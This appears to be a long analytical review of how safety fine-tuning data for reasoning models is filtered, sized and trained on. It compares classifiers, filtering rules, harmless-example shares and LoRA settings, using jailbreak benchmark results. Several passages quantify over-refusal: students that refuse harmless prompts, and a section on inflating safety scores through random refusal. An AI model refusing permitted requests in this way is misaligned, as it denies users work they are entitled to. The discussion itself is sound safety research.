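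A binary safety classifier, such as Llama-Guard or ReasoningShield, labels each response safe or unsafe and would probably pass this one. The check for explicit refusal used in RealSafe-R1 would probably pass it too. Refusal checks are cruder because they reject a kind reply that gives a suicidal user a helpline number but doesn't explicitly refuse. A check that only matches typical refusal wording also passes a response that apologizes and then explains how to commit the crime.

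Jiang and colleagues compared several automatic checks with human labels on 272 responses from six reasoning models. Llama-Guard matched the human labels on 88.2% of the responses, and a search for refusal phrases matched them on 70.2%. The researchers had already dropped 88 responses whose safety was unclear, so both figures exclude the hardest cases.

A scored judge is a general model that grades each response on several criteria, and the developer chooses the score needed to pass. It might give the pirate refusal full marks for safety but deduct points for the detour in the reasoning. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how informative an example is for the student. If the student would already refuse the pirate request in much the same words, the example scores low, however good the refusal is.

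### STAR-1's perfect scores

GPT-4o scored the responses for STAR-1 on three criteria, only one of which is about safety. The other two are about policy use and reasoning. Wang and colleagues kept only the responses that scored ten on all three, which were 2,368 of about 41,000, or 5.8%.

This cut-off is much stricter than safety requires. In the scoring instructions, a safety score of 8 or 9 means the wording is slightly risky but neither misleading nor harmful, so a minimum of 8 would already exclude everything GPT-4o considered harmful. A perfectly safe refusal can fail because it cites an unnecessary rule or skips a minor step in its reasoning.

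R1's answers to the harmless requests passed far more often than its answers to the harmful ones. GPT-4o graded them from 1 to 5 on safety, reasoning and willingness to answer, and 915 of 1,000 got full marks on all three. Harmless requests are easier to answer well, and a top score is easier to reach on a shorter scale. GPT-4o also didn't grade these answers against the policies, so the policy criterion may account for many of the rejected answers to harmful requests.

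To get from 2,368 examples to 1,000, Wang and colleagues calculated a value for each example $x$ by multiplying two shares:

$$d = p \times q$$

Here $p$ is the share of the current examples that come from the same source as $x$, and $q$ is the share in the same harm category. If either share is below average, the value is 0. For example, if 30% of the examples share $x$'s source and 20% share its category, the value is 0.06. An example from the same source in a category with 5% of the examples gets 0, because the average share for eight categories is 12.5%. Wang and colleagues call the value a probability, but they always remove the example with the highest value and repeat until 1,000 are left. They did not test this step separately, so its contribution is unknown.

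They did test the scores, in the comparison with medium-scoring examples described earlier. The table shows how many points safer the students were with the high-scoring set:

| Test | 1.5B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 20.5 | 5.7 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| WildChat | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| Average | 14.3 | 9.4 |

The high-scoring set did better in all eight comparisons, with an average gain of 11.9 points. Average reasoning accuracy hardly changed (1.4 points higher for the 1.5B student and 0.3 lower for the 7B student).

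The test would isolate the effect of the scores only if the two sets covered similar requests, and there is no sign that they did. The appendix gives the medium set's scores but not its topics or sources. Wang and colleagues balanced the high-scoring set by topic and source but do not describe doing this for the medium one. According to the appendix, even STAR-1 is not perfectly balanced, because some topics and sources may have had fewer high-scoring examples. If scores do vary with topic and source, a medium set drawn without balancing would contain a different mix of requests, which could account for some of the 11.9 points.

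The medium set's average score of 7.7 is also ambiguous. A response with 10 for safety, 9 for reasoning and 4 for policy use has that average, and so does one with 7, 8 and 8. Under the scoring instructions, a 7 for safety means the response has minor harmful elements. If the medium set contains many such responses, the test mainly shows that removing somewhat harmful answers helps. If it contains mostly safe responses that cite the policies badly, the test mainly measures the effect of policy use.

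### Five safe answers out of five

SafeChain's filter judges requests rather than single answers, because all five of the teacher's answers to a request must pass. If the teacher answers a request safely with probability $a$, and the five answers are independent, the request survives with probability $a^5$. The table compares this rule with two more lenient ones:

| Chance of a safe answer ($a$) | One answer, which must be safe | All five answers safe | At least one of five safe |
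|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 17% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.2% | 83% |

The five-of-five rule therefore discards hard requests even when several of the teacher's answers to them are good. A developer who kept one safe answer whenever the teacher produced any would keep most of these requests.

The results of Jiang and colleagues' own safety tests show how this works for the 70B teacher. They sampled five responses to each of 60 StrongREJECT requests and 50 WildJailbreak prompts:

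| Test | Safe responses | Requests with five safe responses | Requests with at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 60.0% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 71.6% | 52.0% | 74.0% |

If every request were equally hard, only 8% of the StrongREJECT requests and 19% of the WildJailbreak prompts would have five safe responses. The actual figures are much higher because the teacher is reliably safe on some requests and usually unsafe on others. Even so, the rule would discard whole requests, and with them 44% of the safe responses on StrongREJECT and 27% of those on WildJailbreak.

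The losses in SafeChain itself were smaller. Filtering kept 8,591 of 12,500 plain harmful requests (69%) and 9,297 of 12,500 disguised ones (74%). The two harmless categories have 11,056 examples each and the whole dataset has exactly 40,000, so Jiang and colleagues probably trimmed the harmless examples to reach a round total. The filter may therefore have kept more than the 88% of harmless requests that remain in the dataset.

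Llama-Guard makes mistakes, and requiring all five answers to pass doesn't make its check of the chosen answer any more careful. Suppose the teacher is unsafe half the time on a certain request, and Llama-Guard misses a tenth of the unsafe answers but passes all the safe ones. Then 9% of the answers that pass are unsafe. If all five answers pass and the developer picks one at random, the chance that it is unsafe is still 9%. The rule makes the dataset cleaner only because it removes most of the requests that the teacher often answers unsafely.

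Lee and colleagues tested the five-of-five rule on a model's own answers. Qwen3-8B wrote five answers to each SafeChain request without the instruction to refuse, and they kept a request only if all five were safe. Training on the remaining data raised the model's safety average (lower is better) from 19.6% to 21.3%, while training on ThinkSafe's steered answers reduced it to 4.5%.

This happens because the teacher and the student are the same model. The harmful requests that the rule keeps are mostly ones the model already handles safely, so training on them teaches it little. The rule should do less damage in Jiang and colleagues' SafeChain, where the teacher is a different model. Some requests that are easy for a 70B teacher will be hard for a 7B student, and the student models did become somewhat safer.

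The test changes two things at once, because ThinkSafe uses steering and also samples only one answer per request. The number of samples could matter a lot without steering, but it would barely matter with steering, because Llama-Guard rejected only 0.16% of the steered answers to harmful requests. Requiring all five answers to be safe would therefore have removed at most 0.8% of those requests. Training on unsteered answers with one sample per request would show whether the five-of-five rule or the lack of steering caused the failure, but ThinkSafe does not report such a run.

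### Answers that pass and still do harm

A safety classifier can remove the worst answers and leave a training set with a higher share of subtler problems. This happened when Zhang, Loye and colleagues filtered R1's uninstructed answers with ReasoningShield. Most of the risky patterns became much rarer, but the share of responses with weak vacillation, in which R1 rejects the harmful content but considers keeping the harmless framing, rose from 0.33 to 0.66.

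These two numbers reveal how the filter treated such responses. Let $k$ be the share of all responses that pass and $k_w$ the share of weakly vacillating ones that pass. Then

$$\frac{0.33\,k_w}{k}=0.66 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k_w=2k$$

Since $k_w$ can't exceed 1, ReasoningShield must have rejected at least half of R1's responses. The same calculation gives a pass rate of about $0.5k$ for responses that weren't weakly vacillating, so the weakly vacillating ones were about four times as likely to pass. Passing them isn't really a classifier error, because they do refuse the harmful part.

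They are still poor training data. In the experiment described earlier, with 250 examples in each training set, removing them in addition to the other risky patterns cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison with giving the teacher a better instruction is less clear. The main results average 150 attempts under three conditions, but 150 attempts can't produce exactly 45% or 21%. Both figures fit 100 attempts, so the researchers may have used only two conditions, probably PAP and PAIR. On those two attacks, the student trained on 1,000 of R1's uninstructed answers averaged a 47% attack success rate, close to the 45% here. The RealSafe instruction gave 20% and the improved instruction 8%. If this reading is right, removing every risky pattern made the student about as safe as the RealSafe instruction did, although with a quarter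 as many examples.

Filtering this strictly also discards most of the data. Zhang, Loye and colleagues calculate that removing every risky pattern would keep only 6.6% of it, or about 264 of the 4,000 responses, which may be why each training set had 250. If 6.6% of responses pass the filter, collecting 1,000 clean examples would take about 15,000 requests.

In ReasoningShield, R1's uninstructed responses averaged 774 tokens before filtering, and the 1,000 in the final training set averaged 566. With either of the two instructions, the average length hardly changed. Some of the benefit of filtering uninstructed responses could therefore come from shorter reasoning, and a fair test of the filter would have to control for length.

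A more serious failure appears in Lee and colleagues' re-runs of SafeChain. Every answer in that dataset had passed Llama-Guard, and so had four other answers to the same request. The table gives the share of harmful responses on StrongREJECT, also according to Llama-Guard:

| Student | Before training | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.5% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1% | 57.5% |
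| Qwen3-4B | 8.3% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 82.1% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 63.6% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 54.0% | 46.3% |

All four Qwen3 models became less safe on these requests, and all three DeepSeek models became safer. Harmful answers that the filter missed probably don't explain this, because they should have hurt every student. The teacher's behavior may explain the pattern better. SafeChain's 70B teacher gave safe responses to 55.3% of StrongREJECT requests, far fewer than Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B did before training but more than the DeepSeek students did. The filter removed the teacher's unsafe answers but probably not the style of reasoning that led to them, which the students may have learned. This explanation doesn't fit Qwen3-0.6B, which was less safe than the teacher and still got worse.

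The o1-mini study supports this. Two of its three students became safer than they started only after the researchers removed safe answers that discussed dangerous subjects in detail.

### Choosing examples the student can learn from

Instead of looking for flaws in the answers, PolicyAlign looks for requests on which the student's behavior needs to change. Wu and colleagues start with a written safety policy and have a strong model write requests that would violate it. For each request $x$, the model to be trained writes one response with the policy in its prompt ($y_T$) and one without it ($y_S$). The score is

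$$s(x)=\bar\ell_\theta(y_S\mid x)-\bar\ell_\theta(y_T\mid x)$$

where $\bar\ell_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the average log-probability per token that the student, without the policy, assigns to a response. A high score means that the student's usual response comes naturally to it and the policy-guided response does not.

Suppose the student gives the tokens of its usual response a typical probability of 0.8 and those of the policy-guided refusal 0.3. The score is then $\ln 0.8-\ln 0.3\approx 0.98$. If the student would already refuse in similar words, it might give the refusal's tokens 0.7, and the score would be only 0.13. Wu and colleagues keep the requests with the highest scores and train on them with on-policy self-distillation. They use the policy-guided responses only to calculate the scores, so this filter selects requests, not training answers.

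They compared it with a random choice of requests under the same training budget, using the 7B Qwen2.5 chat model. Fortress is a set of adversarial prompts about national security and public safety. The table shows the share of prompts that the model resisted:

| Test | Before training | Random requests | Highest-scoring requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 37.7% | 74.1% | 87.6% |
| Fortress | 39.0% | 72.0% | 84.2% |

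Selection added 12 to 14 points, but random requests provided nearly three quarters of the total improvement. The model answered about as many harmless XSTest prompts either way, so the extra safety does not seem to come from refusing more prompts in general.

The score measures only how different the two responses are, not whether the policy-guided one is safe or whether the request makes sense. Wu and colleagues say that their filter removes noisy requests, but a garbled request could also lead to two very different responses and score high. The result may not hold for reasoning models, since long traces can differ in many ways unrelated to safety.

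Still, this score and the five-of-five rule favor opposite kinds of requests, and their results are consistent. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own answers without steering, the five-of-five rule favored requests that the model already handled safely, and the model did not become safer. PolicyAlign would rank most of those requests near the bottom, because adding a policy would hardly change the model's responses to them.

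### How strict a filter should be

The evidence is better on what a filter should look for than on how strict it should be. STAR-1's test is the only one described here that compares higher and lower scores on the same scale, and it covers only two levels. Data with perfect tens beat data averaging 7.7, but a set of eights and nines might do as well as the tens and would probably be much larger. Zhang, Loye and colleagues' experiment tested a different criterion rather than a higher cut-off, since a refusal in a pirate's voice might still pass a stricter safety threshold.

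Even the benefit of an ordinary safety classifier is uncertain, because neither the STAR-1 test nor the SafeChain, ThinkSafe and ReasoningShield experiments include a student trained on the same teacher's unfiltered answers. Lee and colleagues compared Llama-Guard with another classifier, WildGuard. Switching classifiers changed the safety average by about one point or less for the four Qwen3 students and DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B models. A small change was almost inevitable for Qwen3-8B because Llama-Guard had so little to remove. DeepSeek's 1.5B model is a better test because Llama-Guard rejected 12.9% of its answers to harmful requests, and its averages were still close (42.2% with Llama-Guard and 43.2% with WildGuard). When the teacher has a clear instruction to refuse, the choice between these two classifiers seems to matter little.

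A test of filter strictness would have to keep the requests fixed, because a higher cut-off also changes which requests survive. The teacher could write many answers to each request, and a judge could score them all. Researchers could then train three students on the same requests, one with answers that scored 8, one with answers that scored 9 and one with answers that scored 10. Comparing these with a fourth student, trained on a random answer to each request, would show what the filter adds.

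Developers could use the same approach, sampling until an answer passes, to apply a strict filter without losing the hard requests. The number of attempts depends on the teacher. If half its answers pass, it needs two attempts per request on average. At STAR-1's pass rate of 5.8%, it would need about 17 even if all requests were equally hard. In practice, the hardest requests would need many more.

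## The number of examples and the share of harmless ones

Strict filters leave small datasets, and developers often present this as an advantage. Wang and colleagues call STAR-1 a case of "less is more" because its 1,000 examples made students safer than SafeChain's 40,000 did. But the number of examples is only one measure of a dataset's size.

### Four meanings of scale

Papers use "scale" for at least four quantities:

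- **Distinct requests.** Improved CoT has 1,000 harmful examples, but they come from at most 200 questions.
- **Answers per request.** SafeChain's teacher wrote five answers to each request, and the dataset keeps one. Keeping all five would give 200,000 examples without adding a single request.
- **Tokens.** In Zhang, Loye and colleagues' training sets, 1,000 of R1's uninstructed answers contain about 566,000 tokens, while 1,000 bare refusals contain 17,000.
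- **Optimization steps.** This is the number of times that training updates the student's parameters.

With $N$ examples, $E$ epochs and a batch size of $B$, the number of steps is roughly

$$S \approx \frac{N \times E}{B}$$

For STAR-1, this gives 1,000 × 5 / 128, or about 39 steps. The actual number is 40 because the last, partly filled batch of each epoch also counts as a step. For RealSafe-R1, it gives 15,000 × 1 / 128, or about 117. RealSafe-R1 therefore has fifteen times as many examples as STAR-1 but only about three times as many steps. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether they combined several batches into each update for SafeChain. If they did, it took fewer steps than the 10,000 given earlier.

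### More examples from the same source

The best evidence on dataset size comes from experiments that draw different amounts of data from one source. In an early experiment that predates reasoning models, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write safe answers to 2,000 harmful requests. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, then trained base models on the mixture.

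Adding only 100 safety examples made harmful responses less common, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. With 2,000, the 7B LLaMA model responded with what the researchers call exaggerated safety to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. The general instructions made up most of the data in every run, so the largest mixture took less than 10% more training steps than the smallest. Longer training therefore can't explain much of the change.

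*SafeMERGE* tested the same safety collection on four chat models, without the general instructions. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports harmfulness scores on two tests, DirectHarm and HEx-PHI, where lower is better:

| Safety examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 / 2.3 | 8.9 / 6.1 | 15.5 / 9.9 | 11.1 / 10.9 |
| 500 | 1.8 / 2.6 | 7.1 / 5.7 | 6.8 / 3.3 | 5.8 / 3.0 |
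| 1,000 | 1.3 / 1.0 | 6.3 / 5.1 | 7.5 / 3.0 | 6.3 / 3.1 |
| 2,500 | 1.5 / 2.0 | 6.4 / 5.2 | 9.2 / 6.9 | 8.7 / 5.4 |

The gains stop at 500 to 1,000 examples, and both Qwen models get clearly worse at 2,500. Every run lasted ten epochs, so the number of training steps rose with the number of examples, from about 30 in the smallest run to about 780 in the largest. The decline may therefore come from too much training rather than too much safety data. Stopping the largest run after as many steps as the 500-example run would help separate the two explanations.

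*DataRx* (2026) found a similar reversal when safety examples were mixed into training on math problems. A small amount of data from the Aegis safety dataset sharply reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The study suggests that the selected examples covered too few kinds of harm, so the model overfitted to them.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples. For each type of reasoning they tested, using 1,000 examples instead of 100 greatly lowered the attack success rate, slightly increased over-refusal and kept reasoning accuracy stable. They conclude that about 1,000 examples are enough.

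That number may be specific to their data, because all the harmful prompts come from the same 200 questions. If the filter passed every question equally often, a random 100 examples would cover about 80 of the questions, and a random 1,000 would cover nearly all of them. The second thousand would add new combinations of questions and templates but almost no new questions. A more varied pool might keep helping beyond 1,000.

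The share of harmless examples and the number of training steps probably changed along with the number of safety examples. The researchers' standard setup includes 100 harmless examples. If they kept these in every run, the harmless share fell from 50% in the smallest run to 5% in the largest, which alone could make a student refuse more. At their batch size of 48, an epoch also grew from about 4 steps to 44, so the student with 100 safety examples may have had too little training.

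Wang and colleagues' two SafeChain runs cover a much wider range. These are average safety rates, in percent:

| Student | Before training | 1,000 examples | 40,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 35.8 | 66.1 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 45.4 | 67.1 | 70.6 |

The first 1,000 examples provided about 85% of the total gain for both students. For the 1.5B student, almost all of the remaining gain came from JBB-Behaviors, where the safety rate rose from 43% to 63%, while the rates on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak fell slightly. Average reasoning accuracy dropped by about a point for each student.

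How many examples a student needs also depends on how much refusal behavior it already has. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used a single safety example to restore the safety of chat models that other fine-tuning had damaged. One example was enough regardless of how many harmful examples had caused the damage. These models probably still had most of their refusal behavior and needed only a small correction. The result may not carry over to DeepSeek's 7B model, which may have little refusal behavior to restore.

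### What "less is more" would require

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, only the SafeChain runs change the amount of data while keeping its source the same, and more data was slightly better in those runs. STAR-1's advantage over the full SafeChain set must therefore come from other differences between the two datasets, not from its small size. The comparison shows that 1,000 examples of one kind can beat 40,000 of another, but it does not rule out that 40,000 examples of STAR-1's kind would be better still.

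To test "less is more", one would train students on three sets from the same pool:

1. all the examples;
2. a random 1,000;
3. a selected 1,000.

Comparing the random set with the full pool measures the effect of size, and comparing the selected set with the random one measures the effect of selection. "Less is more" holds only if the selected set beats the full pool. All three sets need the same share of harmless examples, and the experiment should be run once with equal epochs and once with equal steps. Wang and colleagues had the necessary pool, R1's answers to about 41,000 requests, but they don't report training a student on all of it.

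*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) comes closer to this design. It selects examples on which a model's internal tendency to refuse drops sharply at the end of its reasoning. Training on 700 of them gave about the same safety as training on the full pool of 40,000 WildJailbreak examples, which brought attack success rates down to between 1.0% and 2.5%. Selection by a language model needed 5,616 examples for similar results, and selection by rules needed 21,566. This is good evidence that a small part of a pool can be enough, but it doesn't show that the other 39,300 examples did any harm.

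The most useful test of size so far is by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They compared three full datasets with random subsets of 2,400 examples under the same training settings. Their own dataset, LIS, also has 2,400 examples. Half are harmful prompts chosen to activate as many safety-related features inside a language model as possible, and half are harmless prompts that a safety classifier mistakes for risky ones. The table shows averages over their safety and over-refusal tests, in percent:

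| Training data | Llama-3.1: unsafe | Llama-3.1: over-refusal | Qwen3.5-9B: unsafe | Qwen3.5-9B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.0 | 5.1 | 35.4 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0 | 49.2 | 2.8 | 40.3 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 3.1 | 47.8 | 4.2 | 35.3 |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5 | 50.7 | 3.9 | 37.4 |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
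| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8 | 28.5 | 10.1 | 28.5 |
| LIS, 2,400 | 4.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 15.9 |

Students trained on the full datasets were safer than those trained on random subsets in all six comparisons, although most of the differences are small. The effect on over-refusal seems to depend on the type of data. Over-refusal rose in three of four cases with the full TRIDENT sets, which contain no harmless prompts, and fell for both students with the full WildJailbreak set, which does contain them.

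Li and colleagues conclude that LIS beats the larger datasets overall, and it does on their combined score for safety and over-refusal. On safety alone, LIS is worse than every TRIDENT set, including the random subsets of the same size. Models trained on LIS over-refuse much less, most likely because half of its data is harmless. Adding the same harmless prompts to a random TRIDENT subset would show how much the careful selection of harmful prompts contributes.

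### What harmless examples do

Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained the 7B student with and without the 100 harmless XSTest prompts, which made up 9% of the examples. Across three types of reasoning, removing the prompts lowered attack success rates from 4.0–7.3% to 1.3–2.0% but raised over-refusal from 6.7–12.0% to as much as 54.7%. The size of the effect may be specific to XSTest because of the overlap described earlier.

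Wang and colleagues added 100, 500 or all 915 of their harmless examples to STAR-1. They scored responses to XSTest's harmless prompts by counting full compliance as 1 and partial refusal as a half. Averaged over two students, this score rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Reasoning accuracy rose from 56.3% to 57.2%. The 3.7-point loss in safety is about as large as the gain from using forty times as much SafeChain data. If the number of epochs stays at five, the full variant also trains for nearly twice as many steps, so the longer training may account for some of the change.

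The share of harmless data depends on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. In Zhang, Loye and colleagues' training sets, R1's answers to the harmless prompts average 1,428 tokens, far more than the refusals. The 100 harmless examples make up 26% of the response tokens when mixed with traces from the improved instruction, and 89% when mixed with bare refusals. If every token has equal weight in training, the student trained on the mix with bare refusals was mostly learning to answer harmless prompts. This may be one reason DeepSeek's 7B model became no safer on that mix, but it can't fully explain the result, because Qwen3-14B became very safe on the same data.

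The kind of harmless example seems to matter more than the number. In Bianchi and colleagues' largest mixture, 91% of the examples were ordinary instructions, yet the model trained on it still treated most harmless XSTest prompts as risky. Ordinary instructions rarely mention killing or shooting, so they don't teach a student that "How can I kill weeds?" is harmless.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tests this explanation. It extracts phrases that a student might learn to associate with refusal from the harmful training requests, and builds harmless examples around them. Students trained with these examples refused far fewer harmless requests than students trained with Alpaca's general instructions. In one experiment with Llama-2, these examples also improved safety. GPT-4o similarly modeled STAR-1's harmless variants on the harmful requests.

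When the harmful requests are disguised, the harmless examples should probably look like jailbreaks too. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses harmless WildJailbreak prompts with role-plays and hypothetical framings. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and the prompt stays in the dataset if at least one is not a refusal. The 8B model refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of the prompts stayed in the dataset.

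If refusals were spread evenly, the model would refuse all four times on only about 0.1% of prompts. It did so on 9%, so the refusals are concentrated on certain prompts, and the rule discards those the model most needs to learn from. A different teacher, or an instruction to answer helpfully, could supply the missing responses.

### Buying a better safety score

A developer who reports only safety can improve the result by removing harmless examples. The released 7B RealSafe-R1 model had an attack success rate of 3.3%, compared with 6.7% for Improved CoT. With the same teacher, generation prompt and filter but without its 100 harmless examples, Improved CoT would have scored 2.0% or less and appeared safer than RealSafe-R1.

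One way to judge such a gain is to compare it with random refusal. Let $A$ be a student's attack success rate and $C$ the share of harmless requests it answers. If the student also refused a random share $c$ of all requests, the new values would be

$$A'=(1-c)A,\qquad C'=(1-c)C \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{A'}{A}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

Halving the attack success rate this way also halves the share of harmless requests answered. A recipe makes the student better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones only if the attack success rate falls by a larger proportion than the share of harmless requests answered.

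In Li and colleagues' experiments, the Llama student gave unsafe responses to 4.4% of harmful requests after training on LIS and 2.3% after training on the random TRIDENT-Edge subset. It answered 72.3% of harmless requests with LIS and 48.0% with TRIDENT-Edge. If the LIS student refused requests at random until it also answered only 48.0% of harmless ones, its unsafe rate would fall to about 2.9%. Random refusal could therefore produce about 70% of TRIDENT-Edge's apparent safety advantage for the Llama student, and about half for the Qwen student.

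## The student model and the training settings

Two groups fine-tuned the same students on STAR-1 and got very different results. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's 7B model responded safely to 99.0% of StrongREJECT requests after training. When Lee and colleagues trained the same model on the same 1,000 examples, it gave harmful responses to 47.9% of the requests. The table shows harmful-response rates on StrongREJECT for the three students that both groups trained, in percent:

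| Student | Before: Wang | Before: Lee | After STAR-1: Wang | After STAR-1: Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 81.8 | 82.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 63.9 | 63.6 | 1.0 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 40.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |

The groups nearly agree on the Llama-based 8B student but disagree completely on the two Qwen-based ones. This disagreement can change which recipe looks better. In Lee and colleagues' tests of the 7B student, ThinkSafe led to slightly fewer harmful responses than STAR-1 (41.9% against 47.9%), but in the EOPSA comparison, STAR-1 made the same student much safer than ThinkSafe did.

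Scoring is unlikely to be the main cause. Both groups used Llama-Guard as the judge, and their figures for the untrained 1.5B and 7B models are almost identical. Zhang, Loye and colleagues also tested the 7B model that Wang's group released. It gave no unsafe responses to 50 plainly worded AdvBench questions, while the untrained model gave unsafe responses to 60% of them. A model that responds unsafely to almost half of such questions would almost never give 50 safe responses in a row.

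Lee and colleagues' student seems to have learned little from the data, because it rarely refused harmless prompts after training. It refused 2.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, barely more than the 1.2% before training. The released STAR-1 model refused 34.0% in Zhang, Loye and colleagues' tests. A student that had learned from 1,000 examples of harmful requests, with no harmless ones among them, would probably have become more cautious in general.

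### What differed in the training

Wang and colleagues updated all of the student's parameters. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, the method that trains small added matrices instead. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

where $W$ stays fixed, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be, and $a$ scales its size. With $d=k=4{,}000$ and $r=32$, training adjusts 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Lee and colleagues used $r=32$ and $a=16$, and added these matrices only to the query and value projections, two of the several weight matrices in each layer. They chose LoRA because earlier work had found that it preserves a model's existing abilities.

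It isn't entirely clear how they trained the STAR-1 students. They say that they used LoRA "for all experimental configurations", but also that they followed the original settings for competing methods. These statements can't both be fully true for STAR-1, because the original used full fine-tuning. They probably kept STAR-1's data and five epochs but used their own LoRA setup, batch size and learning rate, since their appendix gives only the epochs, source and number of examples for each competing method, and they list the restriction to LoRA as a limitation of their whole evaluation. Even the epochs don't always match the originals. They trained on SafeChain for three epochs, while Jiang and colleagues trained for two.

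If this reading is right, the weak result can't be due to too few updates. Lee and colleagues' batch size of 8 gives 625 updates over five epochs, compared with 40 at Wang and colleagues' batch size of 128.

The learning rate is a better candidate. Both groups used 0.00001, but the same rate can have a different effect with LoRA. Standard LoRA starts with $B$ at zero, so the added term has no effect until training changes $B$. Developers often use a higher learning rate for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. A rate that suits Wang and colleagues' method may therefore be too low for Lee and colleagues' LoRA training.

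Decoding, the way a model picks each token, could also contribute to the difference. Wang and colleagues always took the most likely token, as did Zhang, Loye and colleagues when they tested the released model. Lee and colleagues sampled one response per request. If a student were slightly more likely to refuse than to comply on every request, taking the most likely token would produce almost only refusals, while sampling would produce many harmful responses. But five epochs on STAR-1 probably would not leave the student so evenly balanced between refusing and complying. Running Lee and colleagues' tests on the released 7B model would show whether the difference comes from training or from testing.

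### Evidence on LoRA and full fine-tuning

The ThinkSafe data allows a rough comparison of full fine-tuning and LoRA. Students trained on it lost more reasoning accuracy in Fu and colleagues' full fine-tuning than in Lee and colleagues' LoRA runs, but all five students that both groups trained were safer with full fine-tuning. DeepSeek's 8B model, for example, gave harmful responses to an average of 10.0% of requests after full fine-tuning and 24.9% after LoRA. Both differences would be expected if Lee and colleagues' LoRA setup changes a student less. However, the two groups did not use identical tests, and other training settings may also have differed.

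LoRA does not always weaken the effect of training. In the o1-mini study, Gemma became about as unsafe with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, although this result may not apply to teaching a model to refuse.

A general weakness of LoRA doesn't explain why STAR-1 worked so well on the 8B student either. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the 8B student's odds of a safe response (safe responses divided by harmful ones) rose 32-fold, while the 7B student's rose only 1.9-fold. The 8B student was slightly safer before training, but that can't account for such a large gap. A single failed run probably isn't the explanation either, because SafeKey, a method that adds an extra training signal to STAR-1's data, produced a similar pattern. With SafeKey, the harmful-response rate was 73.2% for the 1.5B student, 33.9% for the 7B and 11.8% for the 8B.

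The 8B student may learn refusals more easily than the smaller ones. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning traces from STAR-1, the 8B student's safety rate on StrongREJECT was still 98.1%, compared with 88.8% for the 7B student and 42.2% for the 1.5B. DeepSeek built the two smaller models on mathematics versions of Qwen, which may have had little training in refusing. With full fine-tuning and complete traces, all three students learned to refuse, so the difference between them barely showed, but a weaker form of training could reveal it.

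LoRA combined with a low learning rate is the most likely cause and fits the results, but no group has tested this directly. A direct test would involve training the 7B student on STAR-1 with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at several learning rates, then scoring every version the same way.

Results vary between groups for SafeChain as well as STAR-1. After training the 7B student on SafeChain, Wang's and Jiang's groups differed by 11.5 points on StrongREJECT, and Lee's group measured a safety rate of 45.4%, lower than both. A 10-point difference between two datasets is therefore hard to interpret if different groups did the training.

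### Learning rates and epochs

In the earlier version of their study, Zhang, Loye and colleagues compared learning rates of 0.000005, 0.00001 and 0.00002, training for one, three or five epochs. They used four kinds of safety data: R1's uninstructed answers, R1's answers under the improved instruction, and GPT-4o's answers in the short and template formats. The students were DeepSeek's 7B model and s1.1-3B, a smaller relative of the s1.1-32B model in the safety tax experiment.

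Short and template reasoning worked best with a low learning rate and few epochs, while longer traces needed a higher rate or more epochs. Short formats also led to much more over-refusal when the settings were poorly chosen. The researchers suggest that students overfit to the simple patterns in these examples.

Comparing short and long traces fairly requires tuning the training settings for each. A student trained on long traces for one epoch at a low learning rate may look unsafe only because it hasn't finished learning them. Five epochs at a high rate may make a student trained on short traces refuse too much, and researchers would then wrongly blame the trace format.

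The rest of the training mix also matters. Those runs included 4,000 math problems alongside the 1,000 safety examples. When the researchers removed the math problems, they had more difficulty finding a good setting for the short formats. One epoch at the lowest learning rate left too many successful attacks, and further training quickly increased over-refusal. Over-refusal rose more slowly with the longer traces. Removing the math problems also reduces the number of updates per epoch, so the two sets of runs differ in the amount of training as well as in content.

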